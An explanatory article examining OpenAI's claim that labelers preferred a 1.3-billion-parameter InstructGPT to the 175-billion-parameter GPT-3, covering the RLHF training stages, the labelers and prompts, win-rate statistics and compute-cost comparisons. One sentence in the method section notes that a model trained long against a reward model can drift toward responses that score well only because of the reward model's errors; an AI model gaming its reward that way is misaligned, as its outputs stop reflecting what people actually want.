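# Why labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and what the result showed

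## The two models and the claim OpenAI made

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, with the help of paid human workers, to do what users ask. In January 2022, the company reported that these workers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually given as its number of parameters.

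The labelers' preference for the much smaller model needs explaining because it ran against the trend of the preceding years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, traced how language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and observed that each increase had brought better text, better performance on language tasks, or both. GPT-3 was about ten times larger than the largest of those models.

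### What GPT-3 does with an instruction

GPT-3 is a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. A user supplies some text, the prompt, and the model produces a likely continuation one token at a time. Brown and colleagues trained eight such models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They used the name "GPT-3" for the largest, though OpenAI's later work also uses it for the smaller ones.

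To GPT-3, an instruction is just more text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, includes a sample in an appendix that shows this. The prompt defines serendipity as events happening by chance in a happy or beneficial way, then asks for the word in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote a new definition (the ability to see something good in something bad) and repeated the request, then did this twice more with slightly different definitions, never writing the sentence. InstructGPT restated the meaning and gave an example about a woman who moves to a new city and stumbles on a marketing job she loves.

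GPT-3's output is a reasonable guess about what comes next, because a definition followed by a request for a sentence looks like an item on a vocabulary worksheet, where another item often follows. But the user didn't ask for a worksheet. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of objectives, since GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token on a web page, whereas the goal is to follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

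Both outputs, like the other model samples in that appendix, come from 175-billion-parameter models, so the serendipity answer shows what InstructGPT training does to a large model and is not evidence about the small one. Ouyang and colleagues also chose this prompt and four others from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks, although they did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 does sometimes answer the questions it is given. Another prompt in the appendix places three numbered questions after a news story on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and GPT-3 gave three numbered answers, the first of them wrong. Questions at the end of a passage tend to be followed by answers, so in this case the likely continuation was roughly the same as the useful one.

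GPT-3 users could exploit this by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. One illustrative prompt listed by Ouyang and colleagues has a heading for baby names, then a numbered list with "Alfred" and "Theo" as the first two items and nothing after the number three. Brown and colleagues had made this systematic with few-shot prompting, in which the user puts several worked examples of a task (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments) before the case to solve. They considered an instruction with no examples the hardest setting, and noted that even a person may not know from an instruction alone what format the answer should take.

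### How OpenAI made InstructGPT

The method is a three-stage form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human judgments, scores highly. Before this project, researchers had developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games and then applied it to narrow language tasks such as summarizing text. The new project applied it to a broader range of requests.

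OpenAI first had its labelers, the contractors who wrote and judged answers, write demonstrations of the responses they thought a good model should give. For the serendipity prompt, the labeler wrote a single sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with GPT-3's original training text.

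Labelers then ranked four to nine model outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, and the gap between the two represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means a chance of about 73%.

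In the last stage, the SFT model received a customer's prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it in place of the labelers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the SFT model's parameters so that high-scoring responses became more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and needed no new human labels. A reward model only approximates what labelers like, so a model that trains against it for long enough can drift towards responses that score well because of the reward model's errors. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model's choice of tokens moved away from the original SFT model's.

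Models trained with PPO alone did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text during PPO, a variant they call PPO-ptx. They found that the mixing made little difference to labelers' preferences. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" in their paper refers to the PPO-ptx models.

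OpenAI used this process to train models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all on the GPT-3 architecture. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. The smallest InstructGPT therefore learned from the scores of a model more than four times its size, which the comparison between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters leaves out.

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT differs from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in both size and training. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT and GPT-3 differ only in the fine-tuning on human data, which is true when the two models are the same size. In Brown and colleagues' table, the 1.3-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the largest has 96, and each layer of the smaller model is a sixth as wide. The fine-tuning should favor InstructGPT, while the larger size should favor GPT-3. If labelers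 still prefer the small model, then the extra training has a larger effect than the extra size on this test.

### The labelers and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It screened candidates by checking how closely they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs. It also graded their answers to sensitive prompts and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, so the labelers' preferences partly reflect OpenAI's.

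Of the nineteen labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly all had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. The labeling team both produced the training data and carried out the main evaluations, which matters more for interpreting the result than the team's demographics.

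Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. Customers had typed them to an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations and released in beta in early 2021. A notice warned customers that their prompts might be used for training. OpenAI left out data from customers who were running the models in finished products through its API, an interface that lets other software call the models, because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground.

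The share of prompts that came from customers varied between the training stages. OpenAI had to ask labelers to write prompts to train an early InstructGPT, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. Those labeler-written prompts make up nearly nine tenths of the demonstration training set. Customers supplied about four fifths of the prompts in the ranking data and all of the prompts for PPO.

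The labelers sorted the customers' prompts by use. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, questions without a source text 12.4%, and brainstorming 11.2%. Classification, which is common in academic language tests, made up only 3.5%. Over 96% of the data was in English. A model could do well on this mix by writing fluent, relevant English prose on request, and would seldom have to answer anything like an exam question.

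### The wording of the claim

OpenAI made the claim on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post on its website. It wrote that its labelers "prefer outputs from our 1.3B InstructGPT model" to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and added that the InstructGPT model was more than 100 times smaller (the ratio is about 135).

The full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed on 4 March 2022. In the abstract, the researchers restated the result but limited it to human evaluations "on our prompt distribution". A prompt distribution is the mix of requests a model receives, including their kinds, proportions and styles. Ouyang and colleagues kept this qualifier in the version they published at NeurIPS 2022, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

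The sentence in the post identifies the judges as OpenAI's own labelers, while the one in the abstract refers only to "human evaluations". Only the abstract's sentence limits the claim to certain prompts. Together, they mean that a particular group of contractors, judging responses to a particular mix of requests, preferred the small model's output. This is narrower than the claim people usually repeat. Neither sentence gives a percentage or addresses knowledge or reasoning ability.

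OpenAI also announced in the post that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, replacing the original GPT-3. It explained in a footnote that the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. Customers' experience with the API is therefore not a direct test of the models in the paper.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the result that training on human feedback costs little and, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers send, makes a model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would. A more sceptical reading is that the test favoured InstructGPT, which had learned from the same labelers who judged it and from the same source of prompts, while GPT-3 had learned from neither. It is also possible that GPT-3 already had the ability but the prompts didn't bring it out. OpenAI makes a similar point in its post,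 saying that the training "unlocks" capabilities that were hard to bring out by prompting alone.

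## How the preference was measured and what the figures were

OpenAI tested the models on 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts it had kept out of training. It separated the data by customer because one customer can send many versions of the same request, as a company might when designing a tool to write product descriptions. If OpenAI had split the prompts at random, it would have tested InstructGPT on some prompts nearly identical to those used in training. OpenAI also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer.

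*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists an average of 1.81 test prompts per customer, which implies about 1,770 customers. Half of the prompts had 49 tokens or fewer, which is a sentence or two. About 12% called for an answer based only on text in the prompt, such as a summary, and about 11% asked for an opinion. Labelers found the customer's intent unclear in 7.9% of prompts.

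The results measure the preferences of contracted labelers, not of the customers who wrote the prompts. A labeler had to work out from the prompt alone what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler's interpretation could differ from the customer's intent. For example, a "short" product description might mean ten words to the customer and a hundred to the labeler.

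### How labelers rated and ranked the outputs

For each prompt, a labeler read outputs from several models. The labeler first rated each output's overall quality separately, on a Likert scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). In a screenshot of the labeling page, the output appears under the heading "Output A", with no model name.

The labeler also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it attempted the wrong task, ignored a limit set in the prompt, made up facts or contained violent content. OpenAI had earlier asked whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. The models differed clearly on only four of the questions. Most of the other problems were too rare in customers' prompts for a meaningful comparison.

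After rating the outputs one by one, the labeler saw them all together and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking can separate outputs that have the same rating, since two answers may both deserve a 5 even though one is a little clearer. OpenAI encouraged labelers to tie two outputs that seemed about equally good. It dropped ties when it trained the reward model, but Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties in the evaluation.

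To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons. When several labelers from the training team judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. If the disagreement is random, it favors neither model but pulls the results towards 50%, because some judgments are close to coin tosses.

### What OpenAI told the labelers to value

For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked labelers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output follows the user's intention. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, and doesn't ramble or repeat information from the question. GPT-3's answer to the serendipity prompt fails this standard because it kept repeating the request.

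A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should reject the premise, and replying that the reason isn't totally clear would be misleading. A harmless output doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, institutions or the environment. Labelers were to mark down insults to particular groups, violent or sexual content that the user hadn't asked for, and bad real-world advice.

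When these aims conflicted, OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. The exception was when one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. For example, if one summary of a film covers the whole plot but misnames a minor character, and another is accurate but stops after the first scene, the labeler can prefer the fuller one. If the small error were in the dose of a medicine, the labeler should prefer the accurate output even though it is less complete.

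When two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, OpenAI told labelers to give a lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or to call a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, it suggested they ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help.

OpenAI had given labelers the opposite priority while they produced the training data, telling them to put helpfulness to the user first. The judges in the final evaluation therefore applied a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned. This probably mattered less than it might seem, because nearly half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing. A labeler comparing two stories about a frog has few facts to check and will mostly judge how well each story follows the user's request.

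### Win rates and the main chart

Ouyang and colleagues summarized these judgments as win rates. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its output to that of a fixed baseline, the 175B SFT model, which was trained on labelers' demonstrations but not on their rankings.

The researchers chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. Against a very weak baseline, a good model might have a win rate of 96% and an excellent one 98%, a difference that would be hard to detect. The same two models' win rates would be further apart against a middling baseline.

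A win rate of 50% means that a model is level with the 175B SFT model, which labelers liked considerably more than GPT-3. Labelers can therefore prefer a model to GPT-3 even if its win rate is below 50%. For the claim about the small InstructGPT, the relevant comparison is between its win rate and that of the 175B GPT-3.

The main chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* plots these win rates for all three model sizes, with a line for each of five methods: GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix (worked examples that two of the researchers competed to write), SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx. GPT-3 alone did worst. The prefix improved it substantially, SFT did better still, and PPO and PPO-ptx did best.

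Ouyang and colleagues add in the paper's introduction that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix.

Ouyang and colleagues don't give most of the chart's win rates as numbers. The vertical axis is labeled only at 20%, 40% and 60%, and the text ranks the models without giving a value for each size. The 175B SFT model is at 50% by definition, since the other models are compared against it. Elsewhere, they report a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% for InstructGPT, in a passage comparing it with other 175B models. They give no such figure for the 1.3B InstructGPT or the 175B GPT-3, so an exact win rate quoted for either is probably an estimate from the chart.

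### The 85% figure and the model it belongs to

Ouyang and colleagues also report head-to-head results, in which labelers compared two models' outputs directly, without using the SFT model as a baseline. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to the 175B GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix in 71 ± 4%.

The 85% figure compares two models of the same size, so it measures the effect of InstructGPT's training when size is equal. A hurried reader could mistake it for the rate at which labelers preferred the 1.3B model to the 175B GPT-3, because the paper's introduction reports that result three sentences earlier in the same paragraph. The text contains no head-to-head percentage for the 1.3B model.

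| Comparison | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| 175B InstructGPT and 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| 175B InstructGPT and 175B GPT-3 with few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| 175B InstructGPT and 175B SFT | 73.4 ± 2% |
| 1.3B InstructGPT and 175B GPT-3 | Preferred, but no percentage in the text |
| 1.3B InstructGPT and 175B GPT-3 with few-shot prefix | Preferred, but no percentage in the text |

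The margins of error give an idea of how many comparisons OpenAI made, which Ouyang and colleagues don't state for the head-to-head results. They use 95% confidence intervals for the error bars in the paper. If the same applies to these margins, the usual formula for a share p measured in n independent comparisons is:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p at 0.85 and the margin at 0.03, n comes to about 540. The margin is rounded, so its true value could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 points, which puts n between 400 and nearly 800. The 71 ± 4% result gives about 490. Each head-to-head result is therefore probably equivalent to roughly 500 independent comparisons, about a sixth of the number of prompts in the test set. By the same arithmetic, the win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against the SFT model is equivalent to about 1,900.

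The number of judgments may be higher. When a labeler ranks several outputs for one prompt, the resulting comparisons aren't fully independent, so each adds less information than a comparison by a new labeler on a new prompt would.

Five hundred comparisons are more than enough to show that an 85% preference isn't due to chance. But the margin of error covers only random variation in which prompts, outputs and judgments were sampled, not how much the result would have changed if OpenAI had hired a different team of labelers or given them different instructions.

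### Inferring the small model's lead

The published figures compare each model with the 175B SFT model. The 1.3B InstructGPT did better in this comparison than the 175B GPT-3, which suggests that labelers would also prefer it to GPT-3 directly. OpenAI may well have direct comparisons, since labelers ranked several outputs at once, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report any percentage from them.

The inference is reasonable, though not logically certain. Imagine ten prompts on which labelers rank the outputs of three models as follows:

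- On four prompts, GPT-3 comes first, the small InstructGPT second and SFT third.
- On two prompts, the small InstructGPT comes first, SFT second and GPT-3 third.
- On four prompts, SFT comes first, GPT-3 second and the small InstructGPT third.

In an invented case with ten prompts, labelers prefer the small InstructGPT to SFT on six and GPT-3 to SFT on only four, yet they prefer GPT-3 to the small InstructGPT on eight. Nothing in the paper suggests that the real rankings looked like this, but the example shows that inferring a preference between two models from their win rates against SFT requires an assumption about how these preferences are related.

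A standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. It assigns each competitor a single strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. OpenAI's reward model works the same way, with a score for each response in place of a strength for each model. If a and b are the win rates of models A and B against the same opponent, then:

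$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\text{logit } a - \text{logit } b)$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns a logit back into a probability. Subtracting the two logits removes the shared opponent's strength and leaves the difference in strength between A and B. In ordinary odds, which are easier to follow, this means dividing A's odds of beating the opponent by B's.

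The paper contains enough figures to test this method on two pairs of models. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the 175B GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, both public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues report how each copy did against the SFT model and directly against InstructGPT. The predictions below are calculated from those figures and don't appear in the paper.

InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% corresponds to odds of about 2.76 to 1, and the FLAN model's win rate of 29.8% corresponds to odds of 0.42 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 6.5 to 1, so InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model in about 87% of direct comparisons. The same calculation for the T0 model, which had a win rate of 26.8%, gives about 88%.

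| InstructGPT's opponent | Opponent's win rate against SFT | Predicted win rate for InstructGPT | Measured win rate for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN model | 29.8% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |
| T0 model | 26.8% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |

The method predicted the right winner both times but overstated the margin by about nine percentage points. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. Even if every win rate in the FLAN calculation were at the end of its interval that brings the prediction and the measurement closest together, the prediction would be about 84% and the measured result 82%.

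Random judgments are one possible cause. Suppose that in 40% of comparisons the two outputs are so similar, or the prompt so unclear, that the labeler effectively picks at random. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for the other 60%, the predictions fall to about 79% for both FLAN and T0, very close to what OpenAI measured. The 40% was chosen to fit those results, and it can't apply to every pair of models. With that many random picks, no model could win more than 80% of its comparisons, but the 175B InstructGPT won 85% against GPT-3. GPT-3's failures may have been more obvious, leaving fewer close calls.

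The chart is a poor guide to the size of a head-to-head result, and its missing values can't be reliably estimated from the head-to-head results either. InstructGPT's 71% against GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix would put the prefixed GPT-3 at about 53% against SFT, but Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT did better.

The check gives more support to the claim that labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3 than to any particular percentage. It is also an easy test of which of two models labelers prefer, because InstructGPT was more than 40 points ahead of the FLAN and T0 models against the shared opponent. An inference from a narrower lead would be less secure. A head-to-head percentage calculated from the small model's lead on the chart is probably too high.

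### Whether ratings and comparisons capture preferences

The figures so far come from labelers' choices between outputs. The ratings from 1 to 7 played a smaller part, but OpenAI used them to choose the final PPO models. It trained versions with different learning rates (how far each update moves the model's parameters) and kept the ones with the highest ratings. Ouyang and colleagues write that the ratings largely matched the preference results.

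Ratings can misrepresent what people prefer. The usual way to test systems that generate text is to collect ratings, average them and declare the system with the highest average the best. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyzed this method using utility theory, the branch of economics that deals with how people value outcomes and choose between them.

One of their objections is that a Likert scale ranks outputs without fixing the distances between them. A labeler may feel that the step from 1 to 2 is much bigger than the step from 5 to 6, but an average treats the steps as equal. People also use the scale differently. If one person uses only the bottom of the scale and another only the top, their average doesn't describe either person's view. Someone who spreads scores widely also has more influence on the result than someone who doesn't.

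Even one person whose rating steps are evenly spaced can rank two systems in the wrong order, because whole-number ratings hide differences. Suppose someone privately values outputs on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up. System X's outputs are each worth exactly 3.0 and get a 3. Half of system Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. System Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, although its outputs are worth 2.6 on average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference in this way, but only when the two systems are less than one point apart in true value.

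They then tested for the problem using GPT-3. They gave 90 crowdworkers stories written by four sizes of GPT-3 and by humans in response to the same prompts, without revealing which of the five sources was human. The crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also used a method Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had devised, in which a person reads five stories from each system and estimates the percentage chance that one system is a better writer than another.

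Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each GPT-3 model's stories to those of the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to show no preference between human stories and the largest model's. Their method produced all five expected results, while averaging the ratings produced only two. On average, human stories were rated significantly lower than the largest model's.

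The ratings failed less completely than "two out of five" suggests. Average ratings rose with each increase in model size, but two of the three rises were too small to be statistically significant. The count also depends on the expected results being correct. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected, based on an earlier study, that people would see no difference between human stories and the largest model's, but these crowdworkers may really have liked the model's stories more.

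The objections to averaged ratings don't much weaken OpenAI's main result, which came from labelers' choices between outputs. They matter more for small differences, such as those between the training settings that OpenAI used ratings to choose from.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's separate objection to comparing individual outputs does apply to win rates. A system that wins more than half of its comparisons can still be the one people would rather not use if it occasionally fails catastrophically. A win rate gives a slightly better sentence the same weight as a useful answer over a useless one. An 85% win rate therefore measures how often labelers preferred InstructGPT's output, not how much better they thought it was.

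In OpenAI's evaluation, labelers judged InstructGPT less likely than GPT-3 to miss the user's instruction entirely, so a measure that gave extra weight to such failures might have increased InstructGPT's lead. However, the chart Ouyang and colleagues use to compare these failures combines all three model sizes, so it doesn't show how often the 1.3B InstructGPT failed in this way compared with the 175B GPT-3.

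## The view that human feedback was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size

In the discussion section of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers argue that investing in the alignment of existing models, meaning work to make them act as users intend, was at that time "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' language tasks. Their reasons were that human feedback was cheap and that it had worked well enough for labelers to prefer the small model.

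Jan Leike, one of the project's two team leads, repeated the argument with two colleagues in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in this kind of training. The fine-tuning had used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. They also reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT, although some found it significantly less creative.

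The argument is that making a base model larger improves its predictions of text in general, and only part of that improvement shows up in its answers to requests, whereas training on human feedback improves the answers directly. Leike wrote in a later blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that pretrained models are "difficult to wrangle because they aren't trying to help you".

### The price of the training

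Ouyang and colleagues give the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 175B GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Training the 175B SFT model | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Training the 175B InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | 60 | 1.6% |

Even added together, the two fine-tuning costs come to 1.8% of the cost of pretraining.

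Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to training on GPT-3's original training text, which OpenAI mixed in to limit losses on public tests. OpenAI used eight pieces of this text for each of the 256,000 responses the model wrote during PPO. If each piece filled the model's 2,048-token window, the total was about 4.2 billion tokens. Training a 175B model on them takes about 51 petaflop/s-days, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. The mixing made little difference to labelers' preferences, so the part of the training that won them over may have taken less than 10 petaflop/s-days.

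Compute was only part of the cost. The twenty thousand hours equal about ten years of full-time work for one person. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made what he called a pretty rough guess that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's, including researchers' time, labelers' pay and building the software. The work took about nine months, from collecting prompts to the final evaluations. He thought most of this cost would have been similar for a model ten times smaller or larger.

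The published compute figures are for the 175B models. All sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining compute rises in proportion to size, and the 1.3B GPT-3 would have needed about 27 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the 175B InstructGPT therefore took more than twice as much compute as pretraining the 1.3B GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues' argument takes its figure for the compute needed for fine-tuning from the 175B InstructGPT, but its comparison with a hundredfold increase in size from the 1.3B model. This mismatch matters because the benefit of added size may differ between small and large models. A company that already had the 175B GPT-3 in 2022 was choosing between fine-tuning it and training something larger, and OpenAI had no GPT-3 a hundred times larger to compare. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, which shows that fine-tuning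 brought a large improvement at that size. How much a larger GPT-3 would have improved is a guess based on the smaller ones.

### Cheap to train, cheap to run and sparing of human data

People who call InstructGPT efficient may mean that it was cheap to train, that it is cheap to run, or that it needed little human data. The 1.3B result most directly supports the claim that it is cheap to run. A model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it processes, so the small InstructGPT does less than 1% of the 175B GPT-3's calculations per token. It also needs far less memory. OpenAI stored each parameter in two bytes, so the small model's parameters take up 2.6 gigabytes and the large model's take up 350. A company that only needed answers labelers liked better than GPT-3's could get them for a small fraction of the running cost.

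The small model also took little compute to train. Its pretraining used about 27 petaflop/s-days, and its reinforcement learning used roughly one more. But a smaller model doesn't need fewer hours of labeling. If Leike is right that most development costs are independent of size, human feedback made up a much larger share of the small model's total cost than of the large one's.

The evidence on human data is weaker. OpenAI showed that about 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 ranking prompts were enough to produce this preference, but the comparison doesn't show whether half as many would have been enough, because it didn't vary the amount of data.

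Prompt counts also understate how many comparisons the labelers produced and overstate how much they wrote. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so the 33,000 ranking prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. For the demonstrations, OpenAI made several training examples from the same labeler-written instruction by pairing it with different worked examples, and the average response to a labeler-written prompt was only 38 tokens long. Including validation examples, the demonstrations contain roughly 620,000 tokens of responses, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

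### An earlier result with summaries

OpenAI had already seen a small model trained on feedback beat a larger one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries the posters had written. They then trained a reward model on about 65,000 of labelers' choices between pairs of summaries, and used it to train the summarization models further with PPO.

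Labelers compared each model's summary of a post with the one the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summary 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

In one respect this is a stronger result than InstructGPT's, even though the difference in size is smaller. The larger model had also been trained to write summaries, whereas the 175B GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and lost some comparisons because it didn't attempt the task at all.

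The comparison still doesn't isolate the value of feedback. Reddit users write summaries of varying quality, while the feedback came from labelers the researchers had trained and monitored. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which cover more of a post. For the 6.7B models, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. If it explained the same share of the gap between 61% and 43%, that gap would fall from 18 points to about 12.

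Feedback also took considerable compute and labor here. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training), and labelers spent thousands of hours on this one task. Labelers liked the 6.7B feedback model's summaries significantly more than the 1.3B model's, so size still helped.

### Turning a preference into an amount of compute

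"Worth more than a hundredfold increase in size" is a kind of exchange rate, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to calculate such rates for many techniques. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model pretrained with compute C reaches a certain score after fine-tuning. If a model without the fine-tuning would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is:

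$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. When a small improved model beat a larger unimproved one, they used the ratio of the two models' pretraining compute as a lower bound on the gain from the improvement. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which by this method implies a gain of more than 130-fold.

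Their published figure for instruction following is much higher, at more than 3,900. They read OpenAI's chart as showing that going from the few-shot prefix to SFT helped more than a 30-fold increase in size would, and that going from SFT to RLHF helped more than a 130-fold increase would. They multiplied 30 by 130 to get 3,900.

That estimate is hard to defend. A gain of 3,900 would make the 1.3B InstructGPT equivalent to a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, far outside the range that OpenAI tested. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combining techniques yields much less than the product of their separate gains. In a footnote in the same passage, they also multiply 4 by 130 to get 520, without explaining the difference from 3,900. They describe the preference measure as overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had optimized the model for that measure. They found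 no gain on many standard language tests.

They estimate that fine-tuning took about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, compared with 1.6% in OpenAI's figures. Their estimate is probably lower because they counted the demonstrations and the responses generated during reinforcement learning, but not the original training text that OpenAI mixed in.

### When size barely helps, any gain looks huge

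Davidson and colleagues warn that a large compute-equivalent gain can mean either that the fine-tuning helped a lot or that extra size would have helped very little. This ambiguity also affects the lower figure of 130.

For some techniques, they assumed that a model's score rises by the same number of points each time its compute grows by a given factor. Under that assumption, if increasing compute R times adds s points and fine-tuning adds g points, then:

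$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = R^{\,g/s}$$

Suppose fine-tuning adds 6 points to a model's win rate. If a 135-fold increase in size adds 30 points, the gain from fine-tuning is about 2.7. If that increase in size adds only 3 points, the same 6-point improvement gives a gain of about 18,000. Using this method, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one set of techniques on a mathematics test, and they considered some of their estimates implausibly high.

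One of their figures for InstructGPT seems to have this problem. They credit its training with a gain of more than 130 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because the 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues report that the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both statements refer to the same scores, the 175B GPT-3 must have scored lower than the 1.3B GPT-3, and the calculation credits a very large gain to training that slightly lowered the small model's score.

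Labelers' preferences may be a milder case of the same thing. Davidson and colleagues also read OpenAI's chart as showing that the few-shot prefix improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. The prefix required no training, and its author had an hour to write it. If such a prefix can also outdo a hundredfold increase in size, then extra size helped GPT-3 little on this test, and beating it is less impressive than the hundredfold difference in size makes it seem.

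Someone deciding how to spend money could accept all of this and still agree with OpenAI. If making GPT-3 larger barely improves its answers to customers, the money is better spent on human feedback. The objection is stronger when people use the hundredfold figure as a general measure of what feedback is worth. On a test where size helps a lot, such as one that requires wide knowledge, the same training might be worth only a small increase in size, or nothing.

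Later research gives more reason to doubt that the 175B GPT-3 is a good measure of what size adds. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the standard test scores of base models with those of models that developers had trained further. The best scores among the further-trained models rose consistently with pretraining compute, while the base models' scores often didn't, and the gap between the two groups varied by task. A large base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may therefore show little of the benefit of its size.

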